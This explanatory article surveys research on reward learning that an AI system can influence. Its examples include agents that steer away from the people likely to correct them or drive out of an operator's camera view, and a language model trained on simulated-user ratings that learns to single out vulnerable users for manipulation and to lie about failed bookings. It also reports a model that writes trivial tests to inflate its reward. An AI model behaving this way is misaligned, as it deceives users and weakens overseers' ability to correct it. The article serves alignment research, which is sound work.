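An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the system will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the system makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

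### The gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues turned the parent example into a grid of 12 squares. From the robot's starting square, money is one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step subtracts 0.1 points. The banker reward gives 10 points for reaching the money, and the doctor reward gives 1 point for reaching the stethoscope. Until the robot asks a parent, it uses an equal mixture of the two rewards.

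The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one. They compared a standard learner, which adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, with a counterfactual learner, which uses the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asks her.

| What the parents would say | Standard learner's best policy | Reward by its own count | True reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
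| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner could walk straight to the money and earn 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 points. It has learned from earlier trials what the mother will say, but the learning rule counts her answer only if the learner has heard it in the current trial. The learner therefore makes an unnecessary five-step trip and earns 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 points.

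In the second row, asking would commit the robot to the doctor reward, worth at most 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 after a visit to the father. If it asks nobody, its mixed reward values the money at 5, so going straight to the money is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 under that reward. The correct reward gives the money no value, so the same move scores −0.1 under it. A delivery robot that learned this way could score well by avoiding the operators most likely to correct it.

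### Why riggability implies certain loss

A policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is sure to score higher under every reward function that the system might learn. The trip to the mother does this because it scores 0.4 points lower than walking straight to the money under both the banker reward (9.5 against 9.9) and the doctor reward (−0.5 against −0.1).

With an unriggable process, the best policy is never one that is sure to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. All policies lead to the same reward function on average, so a policy that is sure to do better under every candidate also does better overall.

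Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The relabelling changes the scores each reward function gives but keeps the structure of the learning process. Their proof takes two actions that lead to different reward functions on average, raises the scores given by the first action's reward function, and then subtracts a point from that action's score under every reward function. The system accepts the loss to get the reward function that gives higher scores. For example, if asking the mother lowered the child's score by 1 point under both careers, the child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point that follows from asking the father. A riggable process may therefore cause no trouble under its current rewards but fail when engineers change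 them.

### What people would have said otherwise

The counterfactual learner illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An instruction to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago is uninfluenceable. If the instruction is instead to maximise whatever the envelope contains in an hour, it is riggable, because the system can write its own message. The remedy is to tell the system to maximise the reward that people would have written if they had never turned it on, so that it gains nothing by writing its own.

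Formally, the designers choose a default policy and define

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h), with the sum over every history h

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but the learned reward then depends heavily on the default policy, and some defaults can remove the evidence that makes revision during operation worthwhile. In the gridworld, the default was to walk to the mother, which is why her answer counted as correct. If the hospital chose "stay parked in the charging dock" as its robot's default, nobody would have taken over at a wet patch, and the counterfactual reward would have no penalty for wet floors.

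The system must also predict what people would have done, and the designers must define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process at run time, "it will almost certainly be riggable". Uninfluenceable learning requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, but people revise rewards during operation because they could not settle these things beforehand.

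### Acting on the current reward

A riggable process does harm only if the system has a reason to exploit it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares several agent designs on a grid with rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can correct the reward function by passing the user, and can also alter it by stepping on switches.

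A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive later, so it switches on the rewards for both rocks and diamonds and collects both. A second agent evaluates future events with its current reward function and anticipates that a revision would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A third agent also uses its current reward function but plans as if that function will never change. It therefore has no reason to seek or avoid a revision, and in the example it ends up gathering diamonds as intended.

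The third design needs no theory of what people would have said. Its main drawback is that the agent does not protect its reward from accidental changes either. The guarantee also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read it, for instance, the agent may gain by changing it to win their cooperation. Everitt and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that the Q-learning algorithm may naturally ignore future revisions, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take them into account.

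Several methods for revising robot rewards resemble the third design. The arm that learns from pushes never plans a movement to provoke or prevent the next push. In Baidu's offline tuning, the system had even less influence over the data, because the recordings came from human drivers whose behaviour it could not affect. The hospital's engineers would also be fairly safe if they revised the reward between training runs and trained each policy only on the current reward.

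RLIF, which penalises the robot's last action before a takeover, is more vulnerable to the system's influence because the human reaction is the reward. A robot can avoid the penalty by slowing down for water, or by driving out of the operator's camera view. Rewards based on users' ratings have the same weakness, since anything that produces a good rating counts as success.

A Bayesian agent can treat the true reward as an unknown fact and use people's actions only as evidence about it. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, such an agent visits the user as soon as possible. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the designers have to supply a model of how people's preferences affect their actions. If that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. An agent that values information may also go too far to get it, for instance by interrogating the user.

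### When the system changes what people want

All these designs assume that the person has a true reward for the system to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, each of the system's actions can change both the state of the world and the person's reward function, so the same action may get different scores before and after the change. This differs from ordinary drift in preferences, which would happen without the system.

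In one example, a system can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100 per step, but after the first exposure he values it at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the system scores each step by Bob's values at that step and adds up the scores, showing him the theories earns −100 over one step, 0 over two and +100 over three. Any system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

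If the system kept using Bob's initial reward, he would be protected in this case. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his reward, it will keep him believing in them and undo any change of mind. Retraining may not help, because Bob would then ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Weakness |
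|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that path |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system little to do |
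| Short-sighted | The person now, for one step only | Still allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged | One version that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every version, none of which may be worse off than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Shortening the planning horizon removes the incentive for some kinds of manipulation, as Bob's case shows, but it can encourage others. Clickbait raises a user's engagement immediately but reduces their trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it.

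The scores alone cannot show which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. A good teacher, for example, might put a student through something unpleasant that the student later values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, which a system should follow, from changes it may be right to ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a measure of satisfied preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want.

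### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to manipulate people for good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, who rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The experiment used about 128,000 opening prompts in four settings.

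Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. On political questions, it agreed even with extreme views. In the fourth setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

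At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then reduced the share of users who did so to 2% in the therapy setting. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earns more positive ratings than treating everyone alike. If 98 users in 100 reward sound advice and 2 reward encouragement, giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each group what it rewards earns 100.

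Two safeguards gave incomplete protection. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in the booking task. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which was harder for the filter to detect.

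Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. So the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after its GPT-4o update could miss a fault that appears only with certain users. The model's written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it was no safeguard either.

The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, and that the manipulation also occurs in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It does not show how often real users would reward manipulation, because the simulated users responded as the researchers' prompts directed. Williams and colleagues also call the advice setting unrealistic.

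### What real ratings reward

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence about real users. It used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed.

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had acted, or judged something, against their own values, often with regret. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm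 that users recognise, but rewarding a system for high ratings may also reward it for harm that users don't notice.

These ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The results also do not show that Claude learned the behaviour from ratings. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, a standard Anthropic preference model chose among up to 32 answers. Its choices did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so the model did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for those answers or counteract it.

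A system can also change its data by attracting different people. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, drew on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on artificial feedback, giving one copy an audience of 90% Democrats and the other an audience of 90% Republicans.

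On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 40.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. On average, the differences matched the politics of the feedback in all five runs with each model. In a simulation where users also kept choosing between models, small initial differences attracted different audiences, whose feedback made the models differ more. This doesn't require any individual model to plan it, so a system that ignores future revisions can still shape its own data.

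### Remedies and their costs

Pooling feedback counters this kind of sorting. Copies of a smaller Qwen model disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8% when all of it did. Each figure comes from a single run. Pooling also hides real differences between groups, and it would require competing companies to share their data or sample users more evenly.

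Personalisation avoids forcing one answer on everyone, but it gives a model the information it needs to target people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become its users' preferences. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it. However, annotators know less than users do about what the users needed.

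Another approach changes what training can reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a system on

reward for this step + an overseer's approval of this step

instead of the total of all later rewards. The overseer approves a step by predicting whether it will be useful, without seeing what happens next. The system can therefore learn long plans that the overseer considers sensible, but it gains nothing by setting up a later reward in a way the overseer does not understand.

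In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured reward rose while the quality of its programs stayed low. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better.

The method misses good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise in advance, and in 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of the time. It also does not prevent manipulation that earns reward within a single step, such as flattering a user for an immediate thumbs-up. The overseer's approval must not depend on observed outcomes, because the system would again have an incentive to manipulate them. The hospital could use past takeovers to teach an overseer about wet floors, but it could not score today's crossing by whether the operator takes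 over.

Companies can also test for influence directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Such tests could detect a chatbot that talks people out of booking even if each message passes a filter. They would be less reliable against a model that targets 2% of users, since a random sample of 500 people would include only about ten of those users. Testers would have to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, which raises ethical problems, or simulate them, which may be inaccurate.
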